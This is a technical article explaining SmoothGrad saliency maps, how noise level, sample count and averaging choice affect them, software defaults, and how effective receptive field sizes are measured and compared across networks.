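A classifier's raw gradient map is usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the image that only roughly follow the object. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the derivative may change so quickly between nearby inputs that its value at any one input means little.

ReLUs make abrupt changes in the gradient likely. As long as the same units stay active, a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling behaves like a linear function, and its gradient stays constant. When a small change in the input switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps. A deep network has many units, so some are nearly always close to switching.

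Differentiation also magnifies small, rapid variations. Suppose an input $x$ ranges from 0 to 1 and the output contains a ripple, $0.01\sin(200x)$. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.02, but its derivative swings between −2 and 2. This is enough to hide a steady slope of 0.5, even though that slope changes the output by 0.5 over the whole range. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the gradient as a high-pass filter because it multiplies each component of the function by its frequency.

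To look for such fluctuations, Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel along a short path from a photograph to a copy with very faint noise added. The two images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the path correctly. The pixel's derivatives still changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

This shows that derivatives can fluctuate at very small scales, but it doesn't show that the fluctuations are meaningless. *SmoothGrad* left that question open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes something the network learned or reflects a limit of the method. Gradient noise is probably worse in larger networks, since *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements in which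 it increases with depth.

### The algorithm

Write $f(x)$ for the chosen output pixel as a function of the whole input $x$. SmoothGrad computes

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each $\varepsilon_m$ is a fresh grid of Gaussian noise, drawn independently at every pixel with standard deviation $\sigma$. SmoothGrad has two settings, $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$. The noise level is $\sigma$ divided by the range of the input values, so a level of 0.15 means $\sigma = 0.15$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and $\sigma = 0.3$ for inputs between −1 and 1.

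The formula keeps the signs of the gradients, so it is a signed average. The same gradients also yield the magnitude averages at almost no extra cost:

```python
total = total_abs = total_sq = 0
for _ in range(n):
    noisy = (image + sigma * torch.randn_like(image)).requires_grad_(True)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(model(noisy)[0, c, i, j], noisy)
    total = total + g
    total_abs = total_abs + g.abs()
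    total_sq = total_sq + g**2
signed = total / n
magnitude = total_abs / n
rms = (total_sq / n).sqrt()
variance = total_sq / n - signed**2
```

Here `sigma` can be a single number or one value per channel.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10–20%, which they found balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the original image, though they note that the ideal level depends on the input. They saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies.

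They chose these settings by eye, mostly on maps from Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs. No one knew the correct map for any image, so they judged whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the maps for two objects in the same picture differed. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than the raw gradient. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background.

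Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, later trained classifiers on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, so they knew where the relevant pixels were. SmoothGrad made the maps look better and place their strongest values on the digit more reliably, raising the localization score from 0.73 to 0.83. It hardly improved how well the maps predicted the change in output when pixels were replaced. That score rose only from 0.341 to 0.347, with a spread of about 0.16 between cases.

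### What the average estimates

With infinitely many copies, the signed average becomes the exact gradient of a different function. Define

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right],$$

the average output over all noisy versions of $x$. Averaging and differentiating can swap places, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right],$$

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, reach the same result by writing SmoothGrad as a convolution of the gradient with a Gaussian.

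The function $f_\sigma$ is a Gaussian-blurred version of the network. The blur averages the network's outputs over many similar inputs, rather than averaging neighbouring pixels within an image. It smooths out kinks and ripples much narrower than $\sigma$ and keeps broad trends. For the ripple $0.01\sin(200x)$, it multiplies the gradient by $e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$, which is 0.14 at $\sigma = 0.01$ and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at $\sigma = 0.05$.

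A SmoothGrad map therefore describes the blurred network exactly and the original network only approximately. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with other methods that explain a smooth surrogate to improve visual quality. The identity holds only for signed gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

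For Gaussian noise, the expected signed value at input pixel $i$ also equals

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(\varepsilon_i,\, f(x+\varepsilon)\right)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The averaged gradient at a pixel is the slope of the straight line that best fits a scatter plot of the output against the noise at that pixel. The slope shows whether the output tends to rise or fall as the pixel gets brighter. It misses effects in which brightening and darkening the pixel raise the output equally.

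Because $n$ is finite, each averaged value has a sampling error. If the derivative at a pixel has standard deviation $s$ across noisy copies, the average over $n$ independent copies has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* cites a proof of the same rate for SmoothGrad. This rate explains why the maps seemed to settle at about 50 copies. Going from 50 to 100 lowers the error from $0.14s$ to $0.10s$, a difference that is hard to see in a picture but can matter when measuring the faint edge of a receptive field.

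### Two functions of one variable

**Saturation** occurs when a large change to an input would change the output, but the derivative at the point examined is near zero. For example, $y = \max(0, x-1)$ has a raw gradient of 0 at $x = 0.5$ because small changes to $x$ leave the output at zero, yet raising $x$ to 3 would raise $y$ to 2.

The derivative is 1 when $x + \varepsilon$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, so the expected SmoothGrad value is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5:

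$$P(\varepsilon > 0.5) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The second column of results is for $x = 1.5$, on the active side of the kink.

| σ | SmoothGrad at x = 0.5 | SmoothGrad at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

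SmoothGrad detects the influence of the saturated input, but the measured value depends on the noise level $\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.0 nearly doubles the measured influence at $x = 0.5$, though the function has not changed. As the noise grows, both columns approach 0.5, so the map no longer distinguishes an input where the unit is on from one where it is off.

Averaging too few copies may also miss the effect. At $\sigma = 0.3$, only about one copy in 21 crosses the kink, so the chance that none does is 9% with 50 copies and 78% with five.

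Averaging signed gradients can hide an input's influence because positive and negative values cancel. For example, if $y = |x|$ and $x = 0$, any change in $x$ raises $y$, so the input has influence. The derivative is +1 for positive noise and −1 for negative noise, and the two are equally likely. The signed average therefore tends to 0 at every noise level, while the average magnitude is 1.

The cancellation is partial away from zero. At $x = 0.5$, the expected signed value falls from 0.90 when $\sigma = 0.3$ to 0.38 when $\sigma = 1.0$, because more noisy copies land on the other side of the kink.

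Around any input, a function splits into an odd part, which changes sign when the noise changes sign, and an even part, which does not. Mehrpanah and colleagues state that averaging over symmetric noise removes the even part's gradient. They consider this a problem because people expect the map to show a pixel's total contribution.

### Signed averages and the size of a field

An output pixel can easily depend on its input the way $|x|$ depends on $x$. Two ReLUs are enough, since $\max(0, a-b) + \max(0, b-a) = |a-b|$. A network with such a pair responds to contrast between locations $a$ and $b$, whichever is brighter. In a uniform area, where $a = b$, the expected signed gradient is zero at both locations, even though changing either one would change the output.

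Photographs have the same ambiguity. Smilkov and colleagues note that the gradient for a ball can be negative when the ball is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, while signs were useful for digits that are always white. Gradients of opposite sign still cancel if the absolute value is taken only after averaging.

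The standard version of SmoothGrad therefore measures how consistently an input pushes the output in one direction, not its total influence. If distant pixels contribute mostly through contrast or texture while central pixels have a steady effect, a signed map will make the receptive field look too small.

With a finite number of copies there is also an error in the other direction. Suppose the derivative at a pixel averages exactly zero but varies with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ independent draws will be a small random number, roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$. After taking the absolute value, its expected size is

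$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Copies | Residual floor, as a share of s |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.04 |
| 6,400 | 0.01 |

This residue can change the measured size of the field. Suppose the centre has a steady gradient of 2, and a pixel near the edge has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so $s = 1$. After averaging over 25 copies, the edge pixel's gradient has an expected absolute value of 0.16, or 8% of the centre's. With 100 copies, this falls to 4%. At a cutoff of 5%, the first map will usually include the pixel and the second will leave it out more often than not, so drawing more samples shrinks the measured field. Averaging magnitudes instead gives the edge pixel a value of 1 in both cases, half the value at the centre.

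The residue at each location is proportional to $s$, so it tends to be largest where individual gradients are large, and it is zero outside the theoretical receptive field. It can therefore look like a plausible bell-shaped field even when no pixel has a consistent effect.

Averaging the absolute maps of many scenes makes the residue smoother but doesn't lower it. With 25 copies per scene, it stays at $0.16s$ even over a thousand scenes. It can be reduced only by using more copies per scene or by taking absolute values only after averaging over scenes, which lets gradients from different scenes cancel again.

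The $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ rule assumes independent draws. Adding fresh noise to each copy of a fixed image guarantees this. Averaging signed gradients over 100 consecutive satellite images should give more than $0.08s$, because successive images resemble each other and so provide the equivalent of fewer than 100 independent draws.

### Squared gradients and variance

Two other versions of SmoothGrad replace the mean gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. Since a mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, the squared version adds together the consistent part, which the signed average measures, and the fluctuating part, which VarGrad measures. The expected values for four simple functions show what each version includes:

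| Function, with σ = 0.5 | Signed | Absolute | Squared | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| max(0, x−1) at x = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| \|x\| at x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 sin(200x) | 0 | 1.27 | 2 | 2 |

VarGrad gives zero for the straight line. In a completely linear network, it would give an empty map even though every pixel with a nonzero weight affects the output. It therefore can't serve as a receptive-field map on its own, but it is useful for estimating $s$ and, from that, the residual floor.

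The absolute and squared versions both keep $|x|$. Taking the square root of the squared version's average makes its widths easier to compare with those from absolute gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squares to signed values, which agrees with an earlier benchmark that retrained networks after removing the highlighted pixels.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of squaring. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.02, while the straight line changes it by 0.5 for each unit of $x$, yet the squared average is eight times larger for the ripple. Signed averaging removes the ripple because its slopes cancel, but it removes $|x|$ for the same reason. No average of local slopes can distinguish a harmless ripple from a strong effect that has no fixed direction, because they differ in how far the output moves over a larger change in the input.

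The signed version acts as a band-pass filter because the gradient weakens slow components and the noise weakens fast ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the squared version does too, but the ripple is a counterexample because its mean squared gradient approaches $0.01^2 \times 200^2/2 = 2$ as the noise grows.

Their warning that squared maps can contradict each other at different noise levels still holds. A pixel with a constant slope of 0.5 always has a squared value of 0.25. A pixel that contributes $2\max(0, x-1)$ at $x = 0.5$ has a squared value of 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.63 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so it ranks below the first pixel at the lower noise level and above it at the higher one. Their ResNet-50 maps also look quite different at different noise settings.

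### What large noise does to the question

A raw gradient map describes the network's sensitivity to each pixel at one image. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over many noisy copies of that image, and the independent noise at every pixel makes these copies unlike anything the network saw in training. If an infrared channel spans 100 K, a noise level of 0.15 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 15 K to each pixel. Neighbouring pixels then differ by about 21 K (root mean square), even in the middle of a smooth cloud.

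A convolution layer can weaken or amplify this noise, depending on its kernel. For a single input channel, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ reaches the next layer with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert K\rVert$, where $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared kernel weights. A 3×3 kernel that averages its nine inputs cuts the noise to a third. A kernel that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour increases the noise by about 40%. Units that detect fine edges therefore respond all over a noisy image, even where the original has no edges.

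Bykov and colleagues found that the recommended 10–20% noise lowers classification accuracy significantly, because it pushes many noisy copies across the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. They suggest that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from the steep region around this boundary, and describe its mechanism as "not yet well understood". If they are right, part of the map describes how the network's classification would change for images other than the original. Their method, NoiseGrad, multiplies the weights by random factors instead of changing the input. This avoids unnatural images, but it averages over slightly different networks.

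In weather networks, moderate noise can also shift the pattern in the gradient map. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied a regional forecasting network with 21 channels. They took the gradient of average predicted rain around Paris with respect to one input channel and added noise to that channel. The noise changed the prediction by only about 1%, but it visibly moved the gradient pattern, so averaging the maps pixel by pixel blurs it.

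In convolutional networks, noise can shift the gradient through two kinds of layer. In a max-pooling block, noise can make a different pixel the largest, and the gradient then goes to that pixel. With three rounds of 2×2 pooling, the gradient can move by up to $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ pixels in each direction. Noise can also switch on ReLUs that were off for the original image, which lets the gradient pass through them.

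Essafouri and colleagues call these new routes spurious. In the saturation example, however, the same effect was useful because it revealed an input that the raw gradient missed. Whether a route is useful or spurious depends on whether realistic changes to the scene would also switch the unit on. Random speckle can't show this, because it switches on units that no real cloud would.

Their alternative to pixel-by-pixel averaging, WassersteinGrad, takes absolute values and rescales each map to sum to one. It then looks for the pattern closest to all the maps, measuring closeness by how far values must move to turn one map into another. They report better results than gradient baselines on several measures. The method suits finding where influence lies in one particular scene. Across similar scenes, the spread between maps includes locations that matter, so removing it would make the field too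 small. The rescaling also discards each map's overall strength, so a scene with almost no gradient counts as much as any other.

### Samples outside the valid range

Noise can also push values outside the data's valid range, such as by making a pixel darker than black. Zhou and colleagues made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 photographs at a noise level of 0.2. They found that 12.62% of pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image had some of these values.

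The probability that noise pushes a pixel outside the valid range depends on the pixel's value. For a pixel in the middle of the range, both limits are 2.5 standard deviations away, and about 1% of samples cross one of them. A black or white pixel is already at a limit, so half of its samples cross it.

Zhou and colleagues blame these samples for the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps after many copies. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own standard deviation according to its distance from the nearest limit:

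$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min\left(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\ |x_i - x_{\max}|\right)}{\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erfinv}\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)},$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function and $c$ is a confidence level, normally 0.95. The denominator is then about 2.24. For values between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.5 gets $\sigma = 0.22$, one at 0.9 gets 0.045, and one at exactly 0 or 1 gets no noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the share of samples outside it falls from 16% to 1.4%.

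AdaptGrad maps look cleaner in Zhou and colleagues' examples and score slightly higher on sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map's values are in a few pixels. For VGG16, the scores were 0.542 for the raw gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. These results don't establish that out-of-range samples caused the noise in the maps, because AdaptGrad also adds less noise to the inputs overall. Its average $\sigma$ is about 0.11 for evenly spread values, compared with 0.2 for SmoothGrad. Separating the two effects would require running SmoothGrad at 0.11. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures evaluate explanations only indirectly.

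A sparser map is not necessarily a better estimate of the receptive field, since a map that misses half the field is also sparser. A more serious problem is that AdaptGrad adds no noise to pixels at the limits of their valid range. A lightning channel is zero wherever there is no lightning, so AdaptGrad could not reveal the effect lightning there would have through that location's own saturated response. The amount of smoothing also changes with brightness, so two locations with the same influence can get different values because one is darker. The speckle also looks unnatural even though it stays within the valid range.

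### Defaults in current software

Software packages use the name SmoothGrad for calculations with quite different settings. Captum, a library for PyTorch, applies noise through a wrapper around another method. MONAI is for medical imaging, tf-keras-vis works with TensorFlow models, and SignXAI and Xplique's *SmoothGrad* offer the method among other explanation tools. Their defaults are:

| Software | Noisy copies | σ | Average |
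|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, with its Saliency method | 5 | 1.0 in input units | Absolute |
| SignXAI | 16 | 1.0 in input units | Signed |
| Xplique | 50 | 0.2 in input units | Signed |
| MONAI | 25 | 0.15 × the image's range | Root of summed squares, divided by n |
| tf-keras-vis | 0 (no smoothing) | 0.20 × the image's range | Absolute |

With $\sigma$ fixed at 1.0, the relative noise level depends on the input range. Photographs standardised in the usual way run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so the noise level is about 21% of the range. For inputs between 0 and 1 it is 100%, which is enough to obscure the image. Xplique's guidance is to set $\sigma$ to about 20% of the input range, but users have to calculate that value themselves.

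Captum's Saliency method returns absolute gradients unless the user passes `abs=False`. Wrapping it in the noise tool with the type `smoothgrad` therefore averages magnitudes, while the formula in *SmoothGrad* averages signed gradients. The default is the better choice for receptive fields, but if a paper reports only "SmoothGrad, computed with Captum", readers can't be sure whether it averaged absolute or signed gradients.

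MONAI sums the squared gradients, takes the square root and then divides by $n$, whereas the usual root mean square divides by $n$ before taking the root. This makes MONAI's values smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a constant gradient of 1 becomes 0.2 with 25 copies and 0.1 with 100. The shape of the map doesn't change, but its values are comparable only between runs with the same number of copies. PAIR's *Saliency Library* has the same defaults: a noise level of 0.15, 25 copies and the `magnitude` option on.

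Other packages follow the published method more closely. The R package innsight's *SmoothGrad* takes the plain mean over 50 noisy copies and scales the noise by the input range. InterpretDL also scales the noise, using a level of 0.1. OpenXAI Project's *smooth grad* sets the noise to 0.1 and runs 20 iterations.

MONAI and tf-keras-vis scale the noise by a single range taken over all channels of the current image, which causes two problems with scientific data. If one channel runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.15 adds noise of 15 units to both and obscures the second channel. A nearly uniform image also gets little noise, while a varied one gets a lot. Computing a fixed $\sigma$ for each channel from the whole dataset avoids both problems.

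Some functions also prepare the map for display. By default, tf-keras-vis takes the maximum over the colour channels and normalises the map. PAIR's grayscale function clips the highest values and rescales the map to between 0 and 1. Smilkov and colleagues found that they had to clip at the 99th percentile to keep a few extreme pixels from turning the picture almost black. For measuring a receptive field, it is better to save the unclipped values, because clipping changes the maximum and any cutoff defined as a share of it.

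### Choosing the settings

Averaging one gradient from each of 1,000 real scenes generally gives a better estimate of an output pixel's typical effective receptive field than averaging gradients over 50 noisy copies of each of 20 scenes. Both take 1,000 forward and backward passes, but the first covers more of the real variation and uses only natural inputs. SmoothGrad is more useful for a single scene, or when saturation makes many of the raw gradients zero.

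**Noise level.** The 10–20% range came from judging pictures of everyday objects, so it is only a starting point for other data. The noise level can be checked by recording the output pixel's value for each noisy copy, which the forward pass computes anyway. The map still describes roughly the same prediction if these values stay close to the original, but not if an output that was 40 now varies between 0 and 60. Essafouri and colleagues kept the change in their prediction to about 1%, and the gradients still changed.

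Running SmoothGrad at several noise levels, such as 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, shows how much the result depends on the level. A field whose width barely changes between them is easier to defend than one that doubles. If the width grows, the noise may be revealing saturated inputs or activating units that real scenes never activate, and you can't tell which from the gradient map alone.

**Number of copies.** For a signed map, the cutoff determines how many copies are enough. If $M$ is the largest value in the map and the field includes everything above a share $\tau$ of it, the residual floor stays below the cutoff when

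$$n > \left(\frac{0.8\,s}{\tau M}\right)^2.$$

When $s$ is half of $M$, a 5% cutoff takes 64 copies and a 1% cutoff takes 1,600. With that many copies, only the average residue falls to the cutoff, and individual pixels will still exceed it. Using four times as many copies reduces the average to half the cutoff.

Averages of gradient magnitudes have no such floor because they don't rely on cancellation, but they need enough copies to sample rare events. For a ReLU that is active in 16% of the copies, the standard error is about a third of the expected value with 50 copies and about a sixth with 200.

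The mean absolute gradient or the root mean square measures how far influence reaches, while the signed average shows whether warming a cloud pixel tends to raise or lower the estimated rain. One run yields both kinds of average, so they are worth comparing. If both are large at a location, its effect is consistent. If the magnitude is large but the signed average is near zero, the location may have a strong effect that changes direction, or it may cause only small, rapid fluctuations in the output. Replacing that part of the input and measuring the change in the output can distinguish these two cases.

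## Turning the map into a size, and comparing networks by it

A gradient map usually fades gradually from its centre, so it has no obvious edge to measure. Researchers have to choose a cutoff or a summary statistic to give the effective receptive field a size, and the same map can come out at 10 pixels or 61 depending on that choice.

### Definitions in use

In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation of the Gaussian as the size and describe it as roughly the radius of the field. To calculate a standard deviation from a measured map, treat the gradient magnitudes $w_i$ as weights:

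$$s^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^2}{2\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from pixel $i$ to the centre of the map. The 2 is there because $d_i^2$ adds the spread along the rows to the spread along the columns. Fitting a Gaussian to the map, as Kim and colleagues did, gives the same answer only if the map really is Gaussian.

For their experiments, Luo and colleagues switch to a cutoff. They count the pixels above 4.55% of the centre value and report the square root of that count, which is the side of a square with the same area. Lan and colleagues count the pixels above 1% of the largest gradient and report the diameter of a circle with the same area, $\sqrt{4n/\pi}$ for $n$ pixels.

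*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* instead fixes a distance and reports the share of the squared gradient that lies within it, so a high share means a small field. One can also fix the share, at say half the total, and find the smallest area that holds it by adding up pixels from strongest to weakest until they reach that share.

### One map measured five ways

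For a round Gaussian map, these measures convert into each other exactly. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the map's height as a fraction of its peak is

$$\tau = e^{-r^2/2s^2}.$$

In two dimensions, the same expression gives the share of the total lying beyond $r$. The region above 1% of the peak therefore holds 99% of the total, and a cutoff at a fraction $\tau$ of the peak gives a radius of $s\sqrt{2\ln(1/\tau)}$.

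This helps to explain the 4.55% cutoff. Luo and colleagues call it "2 standard deviations", and 95.45% of a one-dimensional Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of its centre. On a two-dimensional map, however, the contour that holds 95.45% of the total is at $2.49s$, and at $2s$ the map is still at 13.5% of its peak.

The table gives each measure for a Gaussian map with $s = 10$ pixels. Squaring the gradients first divides $s$ by $\sqrt{2}$.

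| Measure | Radius of the region | Value from absolute gradients | Value from squared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 1.00s | 10 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Radius holding half the total | 1.18s | 11.8 pixels | 8.3 pixels |
| Square root of the count above 4.55% of the centre | 2.49s | 44 pixels | 31 pixels |
| Diameter of the area above 1% of the maximum | 3.03s | 61 pixels | 43 pixels |
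| Share of the total within 10 pixels | fixed | 39% | 63% |

These figures differ partly because they use different cutoffs and partly because some are radii and others are widths. For any single map, a 1% cutoff on squared gradients selects the same pixels as a 10% cutoff on absolute gradients.

The conversion makes published figures easier to compare. Lan and colleagues' metal network has an average field of 12.3 pixels, which corresponds to about 119 pixels above the cutoff. If the map were a round Gaussian, $s$ would be about 2 pixels, and the 4.55% rule would give a size of 8.9 instead of 12.3.

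Shares of the theoretical field need the same care, because some are ratios of areas and others are ratios of widths. Lan and colleagues report that their metal network's effective field covers 9.7% of the theoretical area, which corresponds to 35% of the theoretical width. The street-scene network of Luo and colleagues reached 30% of the theoretical width after training. Lan and colleagues suggest that networks for ordinary vision tasks typically have much larger fields. Between these two networks, that is true in pixels but not as a share of the theoretical field.

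The result also depends on whether you average the maps and then measure the size, or measure each map and then average the sizes. Suppose half the output pixels have fields stretched along the rows, with standard deviations of 15 and 5 pixels, and the other half have fields of the same shape stretched along the columns. Each field has a diameter of 53 pixels at the 1% cutoff, so the average size is also 53. Averaging the maps first gives a cross-shaped field with a diameter of 61 pixels, which describes the region the fields cover together rather than a typical field.

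### Extreme pixels and noise floors

A cutoff defined as a share of the maximum depends only on the strongest pixel. If that pixel is unusually strong, the cutoff rises and the field appears to shrink. A skip connection can cause this by carrying the central pixel almost directly to the output.

A floor of weak values has the opposite effect. The floor may be residue from averaging too few copies in signed SmoothGrad, or it may be real influence spread thinly over a wide area. The next table shows the effect of both disturbances on the Gaussian map with $s = 10$, inside a theoretical field 201 pixels wide. One makes the central pixel ten times as strong, and the other adds 0.9% of the original peak to every pixel.

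| Measure, in pixels | Clean map | Strong central pixel | Floor at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 9.9 | 36 |
| Radius holding half the total | 11.8 | 11.7 | 17.3 |
| Square root of the count above 4.55% of the centre | 44 | 22 | 46 |
| Diameter of the area above 1% of the maximum | 61 | 43 | 74 |

The strong pixel halves the size under the 4.55% rule but barely changes the two measures based on the whole map, because it adds only about 1% to the total. The floor more than triples the standard deviation, because squaring the distances gives faint pixels far from the centre a large weight.

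The size measured with the 1% cutoff is especially sensitive to the floor when the floor is close to 1%. Raising the floor from 0.9% to 1.1% of the peak puts every pixel in the theoretical field above the cutoff and increases the diameter from 74 to 227 pixels. This diameter is wider than the theoretical field because the formula converts a square into a circle of equal area. Real residue is uneven, so the change would be more gradual, but the size would still depend mostly on the residue.

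Measures based on a share of the total are reliable only if the share is modest. The 0.9% floor increases the radius that holds half the total from 11.8 to 17.3 pixels. It would increase the radius that holds 90% from 21 pixels to more than 90, because the floor makes up over a third of the total and nearly all of it is far from the centre.

It helps to use the average of a few central pixels as the reference instead of the maximum. With a 5×5 average, the strong pixel in the example lowers the diameter only from 61 to 59. It also helps to check the values near the edge of the theoretical field. If they are close to the cutoff, the number of noisy copies or the choice of cutoff may be determining the reported size.

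### Colour scales

Many comparisons rely on pictures of the maps, and the colour scale changes how large a field looks. On a linear scale from zero to the maximum, the middle colour marks half the peak, which is 11.8 pixels from the centre of the example map. On a logarithmic scale that covers four powers of ten, the middle colour marks 1% of the peak, which is 30 pixels from the centre, so the area inside it is 6.6 times as large. Extending the scale to six powers of ten moves the middle colour out to 37 pixels.

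A logarithmic scale is still useful because it shows a noise floor or a faint outer region that a linear scale would hide. But you can compare two maps by eye only if their scales have the same type and limits.

### Large kernels and other shapes

The conversions between measures fail when the map is not Gaussian. This matters most for networks with very large kernels, such as SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, whose fields Wang and Xi found to be wide and irregular. It also matters for U-Nets and networks with attention layers, which let distant positions interact directly and can add a broad, faint base to a narrow peak.

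The table compares three invented maps. The first is the Gaussian with $s = 10$. The second is a flat square 50 pixels wide. The third combines two Gaussians, one with $s = 5$ that holds 90% of the total and one with $s = 40$ that holds the rest.

| Measure, in pixels | Gaussian | Flat square | Peak with faint base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| Radius holding half the total | 11.8 | 19.9 | 6.4 |
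| Square root of the count above 4.55% of the centre | 44 | 50 | 22 |
| Diameter of the area above 1% of the maximum | 61 | 56 | 31 |

The flat square has the largest field by three of the measures, but the Gaussian has the largest by the 1% cutoff. The map with a faint base has a larger standard deviation than the Gaussian but only half its diameter. The base holds a tenth of the total influence, but both cutoffs exclude it because it peaks at 0.17% of the maximum. A ranking of large-kernel networks can therefore depend on the measure, even if every map is accurate.

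### Random and trained weights, random and real inputs

*Revisiting Neural Processes* compares nine models on three tasks: predicting smooth irregular curves, repeating curves and sawtooth waves from scattered observations. Each model has between 30 and 39 million weights. The researchers measured how strongly each prediction depends on each observed value, first with random weights and then with trained ones. For each set of weights, they used both random observations and observations from the task.

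For every combination, they placed 512 observations on an interval 6 units wide, drew 1,024 sets of values for them, and averaged the squared gradients at five prediction points. They computed the share of the squared gradient that lay within 1 unit of the prediction point. If every observation mattered equally, this share would be 33%, since the window covers 2 of the 6 units.

With random weights, the results were nearly the same for random and real observations, so the architecture alone determined the field. ConvCNP and SConvCNP had about 100% of their sensitivity within 1 unit. This is unsurprising for ConvCNP, which uses ordinary convolutions, but SConvCNP works on frequencies, which lets every layer connect distant points. The paper's own two models, SFConvCNP and SFVConvCNP, also work on frequencies, but they started with 25–29% of their sensitivity within 1 unit, slightly less than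 if all points had equal influence.

Training then changed the field to suit the task. The shares for SFConvCNP and SFVConvCNP rose to 59% and 44% on repeating curves, and to 70% and 96% on irregular curves, where distant observations are little help in predicting a point. Training shrank the fields of these two models, which had started close to uniform, but enlarged those of the ResNets studied by Luo and colleagues. Starting weights can evidently make a field too wide or too narrow, so a map of an untrained network is a poor guide to its field after training.

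The models may reach further in ordinary use than the measurement suggests, because it used 512 observations and they saw only 5 to 50 during training. With 512, every prediction point has close neighbours that largely determine the answer. If there were only five observations, fewer than two would lie within 1 unit on average, and the model would have to rely on more distant ones.

The share also doesn't measure how strong the influence is. The misleading share of 99% came from CNP, a simple model that averages all its observations, on irregular curves. Its gradient had nearly vanished, so it hardly used its observations, but the share made it look extremely local. On repeating curves, CNP had collapsed to predicting the average of the data, yet it scored 33%, exactly what a fully global model would score. On sawtooth waves, five models had a gradient of exactly zero, which leaves the share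 undefined, so the researchers marked them as collapsed instead of giving a number.

### Fields that change with temperature

Lan and colleagues also compared field sizes within a single network. They trained a version of their grain-growth network that takes a temperature map as a second input, and measured the field separately for each input. Both fields grew as the local temperature rose. A physical explanation is that grain boundaries move faster in hotter metal, so changes spread further in each prediction step. Longer prediction steps also enlarge the field, because changes have more time to spread.

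This is good evidence that the field adapts to the task, but part of the growth could come from the cutoff. When little changes between input and output, the best prediction for a pixel is close to its current value, so the gradient has a strong peak at that pixel. In hotter metal or over longer steps, the current value becomes less informative and the peak should weaken. The cutoff, set at 1% of the maximum, would then fall, and more distant pixels would pass it even if their gradients stayed the same. Plotting unscaled gradients against distance would distinguish between these explanations.

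Something similar may affect points inside the grains. Lan and colleagues found nearly identical patterns there at different places and times, and took this as evidence that the network applies the same rule everywhere. The network ends in a sigmoid, whose slope is close to zero near the limits of its range. Values inside a grain lie near one of those limits, so the gradients there are probably very weak, but scaling each map to its own maximum makes them look as strong as any others. The patterns are too consistent to be noise, so the conclusion may well be right, but it would help to know how much influence the patterns represent.

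### Comparing fields by eye in spiking networks

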